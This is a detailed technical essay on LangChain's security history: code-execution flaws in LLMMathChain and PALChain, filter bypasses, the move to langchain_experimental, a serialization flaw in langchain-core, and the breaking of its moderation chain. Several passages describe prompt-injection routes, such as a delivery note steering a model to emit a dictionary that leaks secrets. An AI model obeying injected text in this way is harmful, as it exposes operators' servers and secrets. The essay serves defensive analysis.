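1. The chain puts the user's question into a prompt that asks the model for Python code.
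2. The model writes a program. For "What is 13 raised to the .3432 power?", the program calculates the power and prints it.
3. The chain passes the program to Python's exec function, which runs it.
4. The chain returns whatever the program printed, in this case about 2.41.

Step 3 is dangerous because exec runs any Python program, not just arithmetic. The program also runs inside the application, so it can read the application's files and passwords, delete data or contact other computers. If a user adds an instruction to the question, the model may write it into the program, and the chain then carries it out on the server.

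*Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* (2023), a developer's blog post, notes that even without an attacker, a model could write a destructive program by mistake and the chain would run it.

Users discussed the problem in issues #814 and #1026 on LangChain's GitHub page. One developer proposed a fix based on eval, which is similar to exec. The fix stopped only some of the attacks in the original report, and the consultants who investigated for Consumer Reports called it "almost as bad as the initial problem". Other developers on the issue had also noticed that the fix was incomplete. The flaw was published as CVE-2023-29374 on 5 April 2023, and GitLab rates it 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

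Eleven days later, LangChain (2023) merged change #2943, which replaced exec with the numexpr library. The model now had to supply a mathematical expression instead of a program. The contributor tested the new version on a small set of maths problems and got the same score as before, so the restriction seems to have had very little effect on users. According to the commit message, a calculator should accept only mathematical expressions, while tools that need to run more general code could use some combination of input checks, a restricted form of Python and an unprivileged Docker container.

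This was a good fix because it limited the chain to what a calculator needs. It still depended on numexpr being safe, but numexpr called eval on unchecked text. Miggo's *CVE-2023-39631* explains that numexpr 2.8.5 added a test that rejects suspicious input. LangChain released its own patch in version 0.0.308, according to GitLab's *Langchain vulnerable to arbitrary code execution via the evaluate function*.

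Some vulnerability databases recorded the original fix incorrectly. Safety, a company that tracks flaws in software packages, gives 0.0.142 as the version that fixed LLMMathChain. GCVE's *PYSEC-2023-18* (2023) lists only versions up to 0.0.131 as affected, although the releases between those two versions presumably still used exec without a warning. GitLab's entry still said in May 2026 that no solution was available. The blog post also said in July 2023 that the flaw had no official mitigation, almost three months after the maintainers had merged one.

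### "Remove CVEs"

Two other chains were harder to restrict because they couldn't work with a library that only evaluates arithmetic. PALChain solves word problems by having a model write a Python program, a technique called program-aided language models. SQLDatabaseChain answers questions about a database by having a model write SQL queries.

In LangChain's discussion #8043, the maintainers proposed moving dangerous chains into a separate package. They expected this to remove code with CVEs from the main package, make that package smaller and easier to navigate, and let contributors share experimental ideas without anyone mistaking them for production-ready code.

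Harrison Chase carried out the first step on 21 July 2023 in change #8092, titled "remove CVEs". Chase's message listed four vulnerability reports that the move would address. Two concerned PALChain, one SQLDatabaseChain, and one a function that could load prompts from Python files. Chase also promised "Zero changes to functionality".

The new package came out the next day, and the old copies stayed in the main package for a week so that developers could migrate. According to a notice on LangChain's GitHub page, the old copies would be removed on 28 July, and the aim was to make LangChain "leaner and safer". The change did make the main package leaner and safer, but PALChain was just as dangerous in the new package.

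On 31 July, LangChain (2023) announced the split in a post titled *Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental*. The maintainers wrote that they had been slow to accept some of the more experimental features and hoped the split would speed this up. They expected to move more components later and promised at least a week's notice before any breaking change. They thanked several people for their help, including Rich Harang and colleagues at Nvidia. A post from Harang's Twitter account is one of the references for CVE-2023-29374.

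For most affected developers, migrating meant installing another package and changing one import, the line that tells Python where to find a component. LangChain's migration guide gave the old and new import for each component. An early version of the guide called the new package `langchain.experimental`, but the released code uses `langchain_experimental`.

Some users reported problems or asked questions about the move in replies to discussion #8043. One person building a database agent could not import SQLDatabaseChain, and importing it from langchain_experimental failed too. A LangChain contributor updated their copy of the code and found that Poetry, which installs its dependencies, no longer worked, and neither did their code editor's setup. Another user, whose application used the SQL and Pandas agents, asked how much disruption to expect and whether it would be temporary.

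These replies come from a handful of people, so they can't show how common the problems were. Still, a week is a short time for a company that has to test and approve an update, and developers who missed the notice would have learned about the change from the error message.

Another user asked whether the CSV agent was moving as well. The plan was to move chains and agents that executed arbitrary SQL and Python, but the Pandas and Spark agents, which also ran model-written Python, were still in the main package in October. LangChain's *Add deprecation warnings* gave 27 October 2023 as the date for moving these agents and the Python interpreter tools out. The July move had covered components with CVEs, so some equally dangerous components without them stayed in the main package for three more months.

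### PALChain's filters

PALChain's own CVE, CVE-2023-36258, came from issue #5872. The first response was a filter that examined the model's program before running it. It turned the program into a syntax tree, a map of its structure, and searched the tree for two things:

- **Imports.** Python programs use these to load extra modules, including ones that can run operating-system commands. Developers could tell the filter to reject any program that contained an import.
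- **Dangerous functions.** The filter had a blocklist of four function names and could reject any program that called one of them.

The proposal also put a time limit on the program. The July blog post called the proposal a useful extra layer of defence but said it would not close the vulnerability completely. Some of LangChain's maintainers evidently agreed. On 29 August 2023 Predrag Gruevski added security notices to PALChain and to CPALChain, a related component for questions about cause and effect.

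LangChain's *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains* (change #9938) states that PALChain's guardrails "will not deter sophisticated attackers". It tells developers not to use the chain on untrusted input, with elevated permissions, or without consulting their security team about sandboxing. For components that write SQL, it recommends limiting database credentials to the permissions the chain needs, since a model can produce a command that deletes a whole table.

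On 1 September, three days after Gruevski's change, researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told LangChain that they had found a way round the filter. LangChain put a warning on the package's download page the next day, and later extended the blocklist in change #11233. The flaw was published as CVE-2023-44467 on 9 October.

The longer blocklist also failed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-375* (2026) describes a bypass, CVE-2024-27444, that let attackers run arbitrary code, and lists langchain_experimental 0.0.52 as the fix. LangChain released that version on 19 February 2024, a week before the date Safety's *PyPI* (2024) gives for the flaw. This fix was incomplete and led to the later CVE over the package's missing opt-in step, according to Corgea's *langchain_experimental Code Execution via Python REPL access*.

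The filters kept failing for much the same reason. Python has many ways to reach the same function, and an attacker can use any one that the blocklist's author forgot. The fix for the maths chain avoided this problem by allowing only a short list of operations. PALChain couldn't easily do that, because people used it to run programs its developers couldn't predict.

LangChain's *pal_chain*, the reference page for the component, states plainly that the chain "is vulnerable to arbitrary code execution" and links to issue #5872.

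### Who should provide the sandbox?

According to Gruevski's message, the maintainers didn't try to build something stronger because sandboxing Python and SQL is very hard, and the sandbox has to be outside the Python process in which LangChain runs. Gruevski concluded that setting up the sandbox correctly "must therefore be the responsibility of the user".

The technical part of this argument is convincing. A filter inside the process can only inspect the model's program and try to predict what it will do. Once a program passes, Python runs it with all of the application's access. A sandbox outside the process can block the action itself, however the program is written.

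The July blog post describes one such design, from a version of Python called PyPy. The application starts a second, restricted copy of PyPy and runs the untrusted program there. Whenever the program tries to read a file or send data, the request goes through a pipe to the application, which decides whether to allow it. The application can also limit the program's memory and processor time. This approach is harder to use with CPython, the standard version of Python.

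The conclusion about responsibility doesn't follow so easily. Software can start a sandbox outside its own process, as AutoGen did with Docker. LangChain's maintainers couldn't administer every company's servers, but they could have made PALChain look for a container and stop with an error if it didn't find one. That would have broken existing applications, and the maintainers would have had to support Docker on every operating system their users ran. These drawbacks are real reasons not to ship a sandbox, but they don't prove that only the user could supply one.

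### A new chain with an old flaw

On 5 October 2023 LangChain added LLMSymbolicMathChain to the experimental package. It handles algebra and calculus by having a model write an expression and passing it to SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. It used SymPy's sympify function, which runs eval on the text it receives. GitLab's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024), published almost a year later, warns that attackers could use this to run any code.

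By October 2023 LangChain's maintainers had good reason to look out for this. They had removed exec from the ordinary maths chain in April and added the notices to PALChain in August. Palo Alto Networks had reported the flaw in PALChain's filter five weeks before the new chain was added.

The separate package may have made the mistake more likely. The maintainers had created it partly to accept experimental features faster, and they also kept their most dangerous code there. A reviewer could have approved a risky component, reasoning that everything in the package was risky. There is no direct evidence that anyone reasoned this way, and reviewers miss uses of eval in ordinary packages too.

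LangChain repaired LLMSymbolicMathChain better than PALChain. According to LangChain's source code, LLMSymbolicMathChain now won't start until the developer sets allow_dangerous_requests, which has no default. If the developer chooses false, the chain is meant to allow only a list of predefined operations, including trigonometry, logarithms, roots and factorials. If they need an expression that doesn't work, they can open a pull request to extend the list. If they choose true, the chain accepts anything, which LangChain strongly discourages unless they fully trust the input.

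Unlike LangChain's other danger flags, this one gives the developer a working component either way.

### Did the move make anyone safer?

The move did some good for developers who never install langchain_experimental. They can't pick up PALChain by accident while browsing the main package, and they don't get security scanner alerts about its later flaws. The July blog post began with one of these alerts. GitHub had emailed the author about CVE-2023-36258 because one of the author's private projects depended on LangChain. A second email, about the SQL chain, arrived ten minutes after the author finished the first draft.

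The gain in actual security was smaller than the drop in warnings, because PALChain could harm only an application that used it.

The separate package does much less to protect developers who install it. Having to type the word "experimental" may have made some of them pause, but the word suggests unfinished code that might change, not code that could give a stranger control of a server. The download page has a much clearer warning about sandboxes and security teams, but developers who install the package from the command line may never see it. LangChain also warns on that page that a component without a security notice isn't necessarily safe, so careful developers have to read the code themselves.

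People who install the separate package also get every component at once. Since October 2023, anyone who wanted only the Pandas agent has had to install PALChain too, and has probably received the alerts about it.

The move had its clearest effect on vulnerability counts. After July 2023, new flaws in PALChain counted against langchain_experimental. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023), for example, appears under that package and not under langchain. A comparison of the main package's record before and after the move would therefore show an improvement that didn't come from better code. In June 2026 Ecosyste.ms, a site that collects data on open-source packages, listed five advisories for langchain_experimental, all about attackers running code. Tenable's *CVE-2024-21513* describes a flaw in one of the package's chains, which queries databases, that an attacker can exploit by influencing the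 prompt.

The counts were a poor measure of danger even before the move. PALChain's original flaw has at least four CVEs:

| CVE | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| CVE-2023-36258 | Corgea's *langchain arbitrary code execution vulnerability* |
| CVE-2023-36188 | Corgea's *langchain vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* |
| CVE-2023-36095 | GitLab's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) |
| CVE-2023-38896 | GitLab's *CVE-2023-38896* (2023) |

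GitLab dates the last two to August 2023, after LangChain had declared an end to CVEs. The main package soon had new ones too. In October, Palo Alto Networks reported that SitemapLoader, which reads the pages listed in a website's sitemap, would follow links to private addresses on a company's internal network. LangChain fixed this in version 0.0.317 by letting developers restrict the domains the loader could visit. Splitting the package couldn't have prevented this flaw, because nobody had thought of a document loader as dangerous.

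The two packages also had separate version numbers, and the databases mixed them up. GitLab describes CVE-2023-44467 as affecting langchain_experimental "before 0.0.306", but that package has no such version. The release history published by LangChain (2025) goes from 0.0.65 straight to the 0.3.0 series, so 0.0.306 is almost certainly a version of the main package.

The error in the entry for LLMSymbolicMathChain could do more harm. The entry lists the affected versions as 0.1.17 to 0.3.0, but the experimental package never had a version 0.1 or 0.2. The only releases in that range are 0.3.0 and a development version of it, both from September 2024. A scanner that applied this range as written would miss about eleven months of earlier releases, which presumably contain the same flaw.

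The databases also disagree about when LangChain fixed PALChain's original flaw. Fluid Attacks' *Server side template injection In langchain* lists version 0.0.247, while GitLab lists 0.0.236 for CVE-2023-38896. This may be because 0.0.236 added the filter and 0.0.247 no longer contained PALChain.

The move was a reasonable way to tidy up the main package, but it gave little protection to the people who used the dangerous chains. It might have worked better if LangChain had created two packages, one for unfinished ideas and one, with a blunter name and slower reviews, for anything that runs model-written code.

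### The package today

LangChain no longer maintains langchain_experimental. It gave the package its own repository in September 2024, but Ecosyste.ms counted only 36 commits there by June 2026, and issues took about a year to close on average. LangChain had already stopped promoting the package by removing it from the API reference. That change came from a branch called "do_not_feature_experimental", according to CodSpeed's *chore(docs): remove langchain_experimental from api reference*.

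LangChain's download page now says that the package "is being sunset". The latest version, 0.4.2, came out in May 2026, and LangChain has since archived the repository, which makes it read-only. If somebody finds another way around PALChain's filter, LangChain probably won't fix it.

Plenty of software still installs the package. Ecosyste.ms recorded 2,525,202 downloads in a single month around the time of the closure, and 51 other packages that depend on it. Automated systems download packages repeatedly, so the number of users is far smaller, and many of them may never use a dangerous component. Even so, leaving code with a known, unfixable flaw in an archived package with millions of downloads is a concern.

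LangChain is also phasing out other packages that hold its older components. It is winding down langchain-community, the shared package of integrations that langchain_experimental depends on (LangChain, 2026). LLMMathChain is in langchain-classic, which will receive security fixes only until December 2026, according to LangChain's *Chains*. LangChain's *LLMMathChain* shows developers how to replace the chain with a small calculator tool for an agent, though the tool still uses numexpr.

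## How a vulnerability report changed LangChain's defaults

Developers could avoid PALChain by not installing langchain_experimental, but every LangChain application depends on langchain-core. In December 2025 the security company Cyata reported a critical flaw in how langchain-core saves and reloads objects. The maintainers fixed it and tightened three defaults, even though the changes could break working applications. Less than five months later, they had to fix several older features that the new defaults didn't cover.

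### Turning objects into text and back

While a program runs, it holds a chat message or a prompt template in memory as an object, which combines data with code. To store the object in a file or send it to another program, a developer has to turn it into text, which is called serialization. Rebuilding the object from the text is called deserialization.

LangChain writes the text as JSON, a format in which a dictionary pairs names with values. For each of its own objects, it writes a dictionary containing the reserved name "lc", the object's class (what kind of object it is) and the values needed to rebuild it. When LangChain's loader reaches a dictionary containing "lc", it creates an object of the recorded class, which runs that class's set-up code. It leaves other dictionaries as plain data.

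The format can also refer to secrets by name, so a saved model doesn't have to contain its owner's access key. The loader looks up the value, if necessary in the server's environment variables.

The flaw was in dumps() and dumpd(), the functions that save objects. Users' data can also contain dictionaries, and anyone can put an "lc" key in one. The functions saved such a dictionary without escaping it, which means marking it as data for the loader, so the loader later rebuilt it as if LangChain had created it.

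According to Cyata (2025), nobody caught the flaw for two and a half years, partly because missing code is harder to notice than bad code. Cyata's researcher began with the loader, where the damage happens, and only later noticed what the saving functions left out.

### How a model's reply could carry an attack

An application that loads only text it saved itself might seem safe. But some of that text may come from a model, and a stranger may have influenced the model. At the online shop, an attack could go like this:

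1. Somebody types a prompt injection into an order's delivery note, and the model reads it.
2. The model's reply includes the attacker's dictionary in a field for extra details, such as one named "additional_kwargs".
3. The shop uses an older LangChain function to stream the agent's progress. That function serializes the reply and then loads it again.
4. The loader finds the reserved name and builds the object, or looks up the secret, that the attacker chose.

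The shop's developer doesn't have to call the loader directly for an attack to work. LangChain's advisory, which OSV reproduces, describes fields in model replies as the most common attack route. It lists 12 affected uses, including message histories, caches and prompts from LangChain's public hub.

The loader looked up secrets in environment variables by default, so an attacker could name a variable and read its value if it came back in the conversation. Cyata also found a way to steal secrets without seeing the replies. A class for Amazon's model service contacts a web address as soon as the loader builds it, and the attacker could choose the address and have a secret sent there. That class belongs to langchain_aws, which isn't among the three packages the advisory lists as open to the attack, so a developer who relied on the advisory could have underestimated the danger.

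The loader could also rebuild Jinja2 prompt templates, which might run code when the application later filled them in. Cyata suspected that loading alone could sometimes run code, but had not found a way to do it.

### From report to release

Cyata's researcher submitted the report through huntr on 4 December, and LangChain's maintainers acknowledged it the next day. They merged a fix for the main version as change #34455 and another for the older 0.3 series as #34458. Both changes are titled *fix(core): serialization patch*, which doesn't indicate that the flaw was critical.

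The flaw, CVE-2025-68664, is fixed in versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025) dates the advisory to 23 December, 19 days after the report, although Cyata's timeline gives the 24th. LangChain paid a $4,000 bounty. According to Cyata, its previous bounties on huntr had not exceeded $125.

### Four changes to saving and loading

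Escaping fixed the flaw that Cyata had reported. The maintainers added the other three changes as extra protection, partly in response to findings from two other researchers, and described all three as breaking changes.

LangChain now escapes a user's dictionary by putting it inside another dictionary with a special marker, as LangChain's *dump* explains. The loader removes the marker and returns the contents as plain data. Most applications shouldn't be affected, because they get back what they saved. But a program that reads the saved text without LangChain's loader may not handle the extra layer correctly. Upgrading also doesn't make an old cache safe, because text saved before the upgrade has no markers.

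LangChain added similar protection to its JavaScript core package in version 1.1.8. Version 1.1.9 fixed how the loader handles data that refers back to itself, and version 1.1.11 allowed the same object to appear twice in saved data. Both problems probably arose because the new code has to search nested data for the reserved name.

The second change was an allowlist. The loader had accepted any serializable class from a set of trusted packages. By default, it now accepts only listed classes from langchain-core, such as messages, documents and prompts, and raises an error for anything else. This breaks applications that save and reload their own classes until the developer adds those classes to the `allowed_objects` setting.

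The advisory is confusing about model connectors from partner companies. Its migration guide says that saved ChatOpenAI and ChatAnthropic objects will load without code changes. But the advisory also says that the default covers only objects in langchain-core, and those connectors are in other packages. A developer who relied on the migration guide could have upgraded and found that a saved chain no longer loaded.

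The maintainers also stopped the loader from reading secrets from environment variables by default. An application that relied on this to get its access key when reloading a saved model may therefore no longer get one. The developer can pass in the specific secrets the object needs or turn the old behaviour back on. Passing them in is much safer, because saved text can then be used to obtain only those secrets, rather than any secret in the server's environment variables.

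Finally, the loader now runs a validator, a function that checks an object's class and values before building it. The default validator rejects Jinja2 templates, so applications that reload saved Jinja2 prompts get an error. This restriction applies only to loading, unlike the November restriction on Jinja2, which the maintainers had to reverse, so developers can still write Jinja2 templates in their own code.

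To load a Jinja2 prompt, a developer can turn off the validator or replace it. The advisory's example turns it off but allows only the prompt template class. This is a better way to opt out than most of LangChain's danger flags because the loader still rejects everything else.

### Why the new default missed some callers

A default applies only when the calling code omits the setting, so the narrower default did not affect several older parts of LangChain that called the loader with `allowed_objects` set to "all". That value permits partner companies' model connectors as well as the core classes.

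This led to a second vulnerability, CVE-2026-44843. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) dates it to 8 May 2026 and rates it 8.2. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564* (2026) names three affected features: one that adds a message history to a chain, and two that stream a program's progress. All three were on the December list of affected uses, so the maintainers knew that these features called the loader.

The `allowed_objects` setting was new in December, so somebody must have written "all" into those calls during the first repair or afterwards, presumably to keep existing applications working. According to the May advisory, the features didn't need such a broad list, though the choice is understandable for a feature that might have to reload any object an application uses.

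An application was exposed only under certain conditions. Suppose the online shop accepts JSON from a customer's browser and passes it straight to a chain with a message history. A customer could send a dictionary that looks like a saved message from the shop. If LangChain kept the dictionary intact and later loaded it, the loader would turn it into a real message object, which the history would store. The model might then follow it as one of the shop's standing instructions for the rest of the conversation. The attack probably wouldn't have worked if the shop had first converted the customer's input to plain text.

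The May release also closed a gap in the escaping. A flaw in LangChain's check for secrets had let some dictionaries avoid the marker and reach the loader as objects. The account that reported it had almost the same name as the one LangChain had credited in December, so it probably belonged to the same researcher. The gap is a good argument for the extra December changes, because with escaping alone, anyone who got past it could still have used the loader to get secrets from the environment.

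LangChain released the fixes in versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3. The main change, listed in SemanticDiff's *chore*, is titled "harden `load()` against untrusted manifests", where a manifest is the saved description of an object. The maintainers also formally deprecated the three older features instead of continuing to support them. Until then, they had only recommended newer ones in the documentation. Developers with a working message history therefore had to plan a migration as well as an upgrade.

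Another caller was in a different package, the SDK for LangSmith, which is LangChain's service for testing and monitoring applications. Developers can use the SDK to download prompts that other people have published. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2555*, the SDK loaded strangers' prompts the same way as prompts from the developer's own organisation. A malicious prompt could redirect a model's requests to an attacker's server. Safety lists this flaw as CVE-2026-45134, also from May 2026.

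To find such callers, the maintainers would have had to search LangChain's packages for every use of the loader and check where its input came from. At least five people reported the problem with the older features, so outsiders were evidently doing some of this searching.

### Is the loader unsafe by design?

In February 2026, between the two repairs, the secure-coding training company SecDim published *LangChain load() is basically eval()* (2026). The post is about the JavaScript version, where the related flaw was CVE-2025-68665, but much of it applies to Python too. SecDim welcomes the escaping and the new default for secrets but argues that the loader is "insecure-by-design".

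According to the post, escaping protects only data that has been through LangChain's saving functions. If a developer passes a user's JSON directly to the loader, the JSON is unescaped. Another objection in the post is that the same text determines both which objects the loader builds and which secrets it looks up, so an attacker who controls the text can influence both.

SecDim's proposed alternative would split the loader into three functions:

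- **Parse** checks that the text is in the right format and not too deeply nested.
- **Validate** compares the result with a policy that lists the permitted classes, values and secrets.
- **Instantiate** builds the objects and fills in the secrets.

The last function would accept only data that had passed validation, so a developer couldn't skip the check by accident. SecDim conceded it might be too late for such a large change. At a minimum, it wanted a stronger warning and a new name, dangerousLoad().

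The title overstates the problem, because eval can run any code, while LangChain's loader builds only permitted classes. The allowlist and validator in LangChain's Python version also already did much of the validation step. SecDim's design would still need someone to write a sensible policy. If the older features had supplied a policy that allowed everything, the design would have had the same gap as LangChain's. But the criticism is fair about what happens when a developer passes untrusted text straight to the loader.

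LangChain's maintainers don't seem to have replied to SecDim directly, but their documentation moved towards its position. In February 2026, Supermodel Tools' *load.py* had a copy of the source code in which they called the default allowlist "safe to use" for simple types such as messages. A later version of LangChain's *load* kept that sentence but told developers never to load data from an untrusted source. The version of LangChain's *load* available in October 2026 tells them to treat saved text as "executable configuration", and gives this guidance on the allowlist:

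| Setting | What the loader can rebuild | With untrusted data |
|---|---|---|
| A list of classes | Only the classes the developer names | Recommended |
| "messages" | Chat messages | Safe |
| "core" (the default) | Listed classes in langchain-core | Unsafe |
| "all" | Core classes and partner companies' model connectors | Unsafe |

LangChain therefore defaults to a setting that it considers unsafe for untrusted data. The sample code on the same page still labels this setting "recommended", and a developer in a hurry is more likely to copy the sample than to read the threat model above it.

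Saved text can still point a model at an attacker's server. The maintainers call this "expected behavior" rather than a flaw, because the loader is supposed to restore a model's settings exactly. This makes sense for a company that needs a saved model to keep its private server address. It also makes developers responsible for loading only text they trust, as Kennedy had proposed in pull request #36642. But developers couldn't have been responsible for the flaw in May, when LangChain's own features were passing untrusted data to the loader.

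LangChain has kept the name `load()`, but the function's JavaScript documentation now opens with the kind of warning SecDim wanted, in stronger terms than the Python page.

In the May advisory, the maintainers promised that future versions would require developers to specify which objects the loader may rebuild. The October documentation still listed "core" as the default. The requirement would break every call that relies on the default, which may be why the maintainers hadn't added it yet. But it would also make each developer think about where the saved text comes from.

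### How typical was the flaw?

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied 295 advisories from GitHub's public database. They searched advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain". They reviewed the 133 affected packages by hand and judged that 84 were built around language models, 16 often supported such systems, and 33 had little to do with them.

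They found no new type of coding error specific to language models. Code injection was the most common weakness, with 24 occurrences. Command injection and unsafe deserialization, the category that includes LangChain's flaw, had 22 each. The flaw was therefore of a common type, but its critical rating was less common, given to only 31 of the 162 advisories for Python packages.

The standard weakness categories don't record whether a model played any part in an attack. To look into this, two of the researchers read a random sample of 100 advisories for the packages that were built around language models or often supported them. They assigned each advisory to one or more of ten risk categories from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The most common were:

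- supply chain risks, such as a flaw in a library or plugin (44 advisories)
- excessive agency, where a model has more power than it should (20)
- prompt injection (18)

LangChain's flaw combined prompt injection with unsafe deserialization. This pair appeared in at most three of the 100 advisories, since the researchers' list of combinations that occurred at least four times does not include it. Prompt injection more often led to command injection.

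The keyword search could have missed advisories that didn't use the chosen terms, and 35 of the 295 advisories concerned packages that had little to do with language models. The researchers counted only flaws published on GitHub, so heavily studied projects may be overrepresented. They also didn't examine how maintainers responded, so the study doesn't show how often a report leads to stricter defaults.

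Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) used a much stricter test in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. They collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components and asked whether an attack had to involve a language model. Only 41 (1.4%) qualified, and about half of those were critical. In 20 of the 41, the application ran code or expressions that a model had written, as LLMMathChain did. Only three involved how a program interpreted a model's structured output, which is closer to what happened with the loader.

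Even the loader flaw might not pass that test. LangChain said the most common way to exploit it was through a model's reply, but a user could also have put the reserved name in ordinary data that the application saved and reloaded, with no model involved.

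## How safety features break, age and are replaced

When a project publishes a CVE, as LangChain did for its loader, security scanners can flag the affected applications. A safety feature that merely stops working usually gets no CVE, so developers find out from an error message or a complaint, or not at all.

LangChain's moderation chain, which Harrison Chase added in December 2022, broke more than once before the maintainers moved it out of the main package:

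| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Probably late November 2023 | A user reports the chain broken (issue #13685) |
| Early March 2024 | Issue #18533 reports it again, and a contributor proposes a repair (#18537) |
| Around August 2024 | Contributors repair a crash that #18537 had caused (#25778) |
| January 2025 | A contributor makes the chain accept an access key directly (#29140) |
| With LangChain 1.0 | The maintainers move the chain to langchain-classic |
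| December 2026 | Security fixes for langchain-classic end |

Some of these dates are estimates. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, so a change with a known date helps to date those with nearby numbers. LangChain's *Commit Graph* gives 2 November 2023 for #12791, and #14354 dates from 6 December, so #13685 falls between those dates.

### The provider changes its interface

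In LangChain's original source code, the chain called OpenAI's moderation service through `openai.Moderation.create`, a function in OpenAI's Python library, and looked up "flagged" in the dictionary it returned. OpenAI removed that function in version 1.0 of the library. Developers now create a client, call `client.moderations.create`, and get back an object with attributes instead of a dictionary. *L3 Moderations via the new api*, a post on the forum of the course provider DeepLearning.AI, shows both calls. The poster was trying to run lesson code written for the old library and couldn't get the result as JSON.

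LangChain therefore had to change how the chain sent text and how it read the answer. Until it did, the chain worked only for developers who had not upgraded the library.

LangChain's moderation chain failed with an error, and didn't let text through, because OpenAI's library no longer supported `openai.Moderation`. zgpeace's *LangChain 64*, a Chinese tutorial, includes the log, which has two suggested fixes, updating the code or going back to version 0.28 of the library. zgpeace went back to 0.28, and the chain ran.

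The test that followed never showed the chain blocking anything. zgpeace had told the model to repeat an insult, but the model replied that it was a computer program and not stupid, and the chain correctly passed this harmless reply. A fixed piece of abusive text would have been a better test than the model's own output.

Stopping with an error is the safest way for a filter to break. If the online shop had been using the chain, its customers would have stopped getting answers, and the staff would probably have noticed within the hour. The danger is that somebody will remove the filter to get the assistant working again. In LangChain's sample code, the developer attaches moderation at the end of a line, so deleting the moderation restores the service in seconds. Going back to the old library keeps the moderation but ties the rest of the application to a version that OpenAI has replaced.

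The chain stayed broken for between three and nine months for developers using the new library. More than three months passed between the first issue and the proposed repair. LangChain must have merged the repair by about August 2024, because #25778 refers to it, but the exact date is unclear. LangChain's release notes for version 0.1.17rc1, from around April, don't list the repair.

### The repair causes another crash

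Change #18537, credited to the Twitter account mattflo, made the chain work with the new library while keeping support for the old one. The chain therefore had to check which one a developer had installed. LangChain's reference page still lists a setting for this, `openai_pre_1_0`.

The chain then crashed for some developers when they moved their applications from LangChain 0.1 to 0.2. According to LangChain's change #25778, the set-up code computed the right value for a setting, but the rest of the chain read the setting from the wrong place. That place held a leftover object, which Python treated as true when the value should have been false. The setting was almost certainly `openai_pre_1_0`, in which case the chain treated the new library as the old one and called a function that no longer existed.

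The fix was a single assignment. Its description ends with "though I'm not sure it's the right way", a sign that nobody involved knew this code well.

The January 2025 change let users pass in an access key. Chase's original code had already allowed this, so a later rewrite had probably broken it, although Exceeds AI, which summarises developers' work automatically, describes the option as a new feature. The January change included tests, which Chase's had lacked. A test that built the chain with the latest OpenAI library and sent it one sentence would probably have caught the first two faults before any user did.

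### New execution paths skip the old check

Mattflo's change also added asynchronous use, which lets a program work on other requests while it waits for an answer. This matters on a server with many users, because a moderation request can take half a second, and an ordinary, synchronous function would make the program wait that long before doing anything else.

Chase had written only a synchronous version of the check. Developers who moved an application to asynchronous code therefore had to adapt it, accept the delays it caused, or leave it out. There is no record of how many left it out, and those who did would have had little reason to report it.

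In LangChain's later code, the asynchronous method passes OpenAI's result to the same function that the synchronous method uses to decide what to do with flagged text, according to Supermodel Tools' *_acall()*, so a maintainer can change that decision for both in one place.

Other LangChain features had similar gaps, such as the personal-data middleware when text was streamed and the FAISS connector when data was loaded from memory. The original checks still worked, so tests of the original routes would have passed.

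A maintainer can reduce this problem by putting the check where every route must pass through it. Hooks inside the agent's loop have this advantage, although somebody still has to write a synchronous and an asynchronous version of each one. The tests for LangChain's newer moderation middleware include an asynchronous version, as Supermodel Tools' *_amoderate()* shows.

However, these tests use a stand-in for the moderation step, so they are fast and free to run. They can check what the middleware does with flagged text, but they wouldn't fail if OpenAI changed its library again, which is how the old chain broke. LangChain would need a separate test against the real service to catch such a change.

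### Documentation stops matching the code

In the pull request, Mattflo described the existing documentation as broken and linked to the page about the moderation chain. The page looked fine because LangChain had written it as a notebook, which saves the output of each piece of code alongside the code, and the saved output showed the chain catching an insult.

Saved output shows that the code worked when somebody ran it. The output doesn't change when a library does, so a reader whose copy crashed could easily have assumed the mistake was their own. The page also told readers to install packages with an option that fetches the latest versions. This is normally good advice, but it made them more likely to get the new library.

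*LangChain-14 Moderation OpenAI提供的功能*, another Chinese tutorial, uses nearly the same installation command and the same example. If LangChain's maintainers correct their own page, they still can't correct the copies.

The description in the code was inaccurate from an early stage. It states that developers can pass in any parameter accepted by "the openai.create call", but the original code sent OpenAI only the text. Nearly the same sentence is in Supermodel Tools' *moderation.py*, a copy of the source code from February 2026, more than three years after Chase wrote the chain. Several contributors had edited the file by then, each presumably to solve a narrower problem.

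Moving the chain also made the import statement in the old instructions wrong. LangChain's documentation for version 0.1 imports the chain from `langchain.chains`, while the current reference page imports it from `langchain_classic.chains`. Anyone who copies the older example into a new project will probably get an import error. That error is easy to notice, whereas a sentence about parameters that have no effect could mislead a developer for much longer.

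### A new architecture leaves the chain behind

When Chase wrote the moderation chain, developers built most things in LangChain with chains. LangChain recommended LangGraph for building agents when it announced version 0.2, and around the same time it deprecated LLMChain, the basic component that joined a prompt to a model. Liu and colleagues, who studied how eight frameworks develop, found that about 400,000 lines of LangChain code were deleted in mid-2025, which they interpreted as a sign of continuing architectural change.

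LangChain's maintainers changed how people built applications, and the moderation chain no longer fitted. They could therefore move it without deciding that moderation chains were a bad idea. With version 1.0 they put it in langchain-classic, as LangChain's page for the moderation module shows, and they did the same with the JavaScript version.

The replacement is the OpenAI moderation middleware, which is in the package for OpenAI's products, according to Supermodel Tools' *openai_moderation.py*. It covers more than the old chain did, but it works only with agents, whereas the chain accepted any text from any program. A developer with a fixed sequence of steps would have to rebuild it as an agent or call OpenAI's moderation service directly. The direct call is probably the better choice because it takes only a few lines of code.

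The move also took a useful feature away from JavaScript developers. Their version of the chain returns OpenAI's score for each category of harm, according to LangChain's JavaScript reference page. The page's example raises an error when the score for threatening harassment exceeds 0.01. Developers could therefore set their own limits, while Chase's Python chain gave them only the text or the fixed sentence. JavaScript developers can still get the scores from langchain-classic for now, or from OpenAI.

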